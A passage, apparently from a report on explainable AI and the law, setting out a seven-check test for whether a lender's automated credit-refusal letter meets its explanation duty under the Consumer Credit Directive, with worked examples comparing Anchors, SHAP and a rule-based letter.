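Mansi and colleagues want researchers, developers and lawyers to study lawsuits together to find out what information decided them, and then test whether explanations supply it. This would base evaluations on real disputes rather than a general list of desirable qualities. But lawsuits give an incomplete picture because many people who suffer harm never sue. The American company Epic, for example, withdrew a model for predicting sepsis after heavy criticism, though no lawsuit forced it to. Mansi and colleagues therefore recommend studying databases of reported harms as well.

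They also point out that companies have good commercial reasons to make explanations useful to decision-makers but few to make them useful to the people affected. If a score averaged over all readers, a lender could score well by showing its loan officers excellent explanations, even if its letters to applicants were useless.

### Testing one letter for one duty

A score for an explanation method is most useful before the lender builds its system. A lender that wants stable reasons, for example, can use the score to rule out LIME. Once the lender has refused an application, it can test the refusal letter itself. That test is better evidence about the letter than any score for the method, because a poor method sometimes produces a true explanation and a good one can produce a false explanation if someone configures it badly.

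The steps below illustrate such a test. No statute or court prescribes them, and the numerical thresholds are arbitrary. The example assumes that a consumer has asked for an explanation under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive and that the lender uses the two-condition rule.

| Check | Pass condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | Before choosing a method, the lender records the provision, the reader and the purpose: Article 18(8), the applicant, comment and review | The lender forwards a chart that its developers made for debugging |
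| 2. System | The stored version 3 refuses the application when it receives the logged figures | The lender tests version 4 |
| 3. Stated reasons | Version 3 still refuses if the lender corrects either shortfall alone, and approves if it corrects both | The letter mentions only income |
| 4. Hidden reasons | Changing any one detail that the letter omits leaves the refusal in place | Moving the applicant to another district produces an approval |
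| 5. Stability | Twenty letters generated from the same record all give the same reasons | Eleven letters blame income and nine blame job tenure |
| 6. Required content | The letter covers the logic of the assessment, the risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The letter omits the two minimums |
| 7. Usability | At least nine in ten trial readers spot a wrong figure that the lender has planted | The letter doesn't state the income on file |

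The letter has to pass every check. The first comes from the mapping by Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, who would also have the lender return to it if later checks revealed a new legal question. The second to fourth involve rerunning the model. The fifth makes stability mandatory, a status it lost in the compliance score, and the last draws on user studies.

Suppose the lender uses Anchors and its letter reads "If income is below €30,000, the application fails, whatever its other details." This letter fails the third check because correcting the income would not produce an approval. A SHAP letter reading "Income and time in job each lowered your result by 0.5" would pass that check but fail the sixth, because it doesn't state the minimum income or the minimum time in job. The two highest-scoring methods for Article 86 would both produce inadequate letters in this case.

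A letter written from the rule itself could pass:

"Our system refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 or has been in their job for less than two years. Our file shows an income of €28,000, from last year's tax return, and one year in your job. Either figure alone was enough for a refusal. The system can be wrong if these figures are out of date. A loan officer read your file and followed the system's result. You can send us corrections and ask for a new review."

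The lender can automate the second to fifth checks and run them for every refusal. It needs to run the reader trial only once for each type of letter. Because the lender has an interest in passing, an outsider with the log and the stored model should repeat a sample of the reruns.

The fourth check is much harder to do for a complex model. It changes one omitted detail at a time, so it would miss a reason that depends on two together. With 40 omitted details there are 780 pairs, and the number of larger combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The fifth check also needs adjusting if a language model writes the letters, because identical wording is unlikely and someone has to decide which differences amount to a different reason.

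If the applicant replies that the income figure is wrong, the lender has to run the corrected file and review the decision. Even if the letter passes all seven checks, the refusal can still be a mistake of the kind Freiesleben and colleagues describe, because the checks test the lender's account of its decision, not the decision itself.

A discrimination complaint would need different pass conditions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) suggests submitting variations of the original inputs in which only the person's race differs. If the results show that race played an inappropriate role, the paper considers that a legally sufficient explanation, even if no one traces the flow of data through the system. An unchanged output would not clear the lender, because the model could still use postcodes as a proxy for race. The lender would also have to compare outcomes between groups and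 justify any difference.
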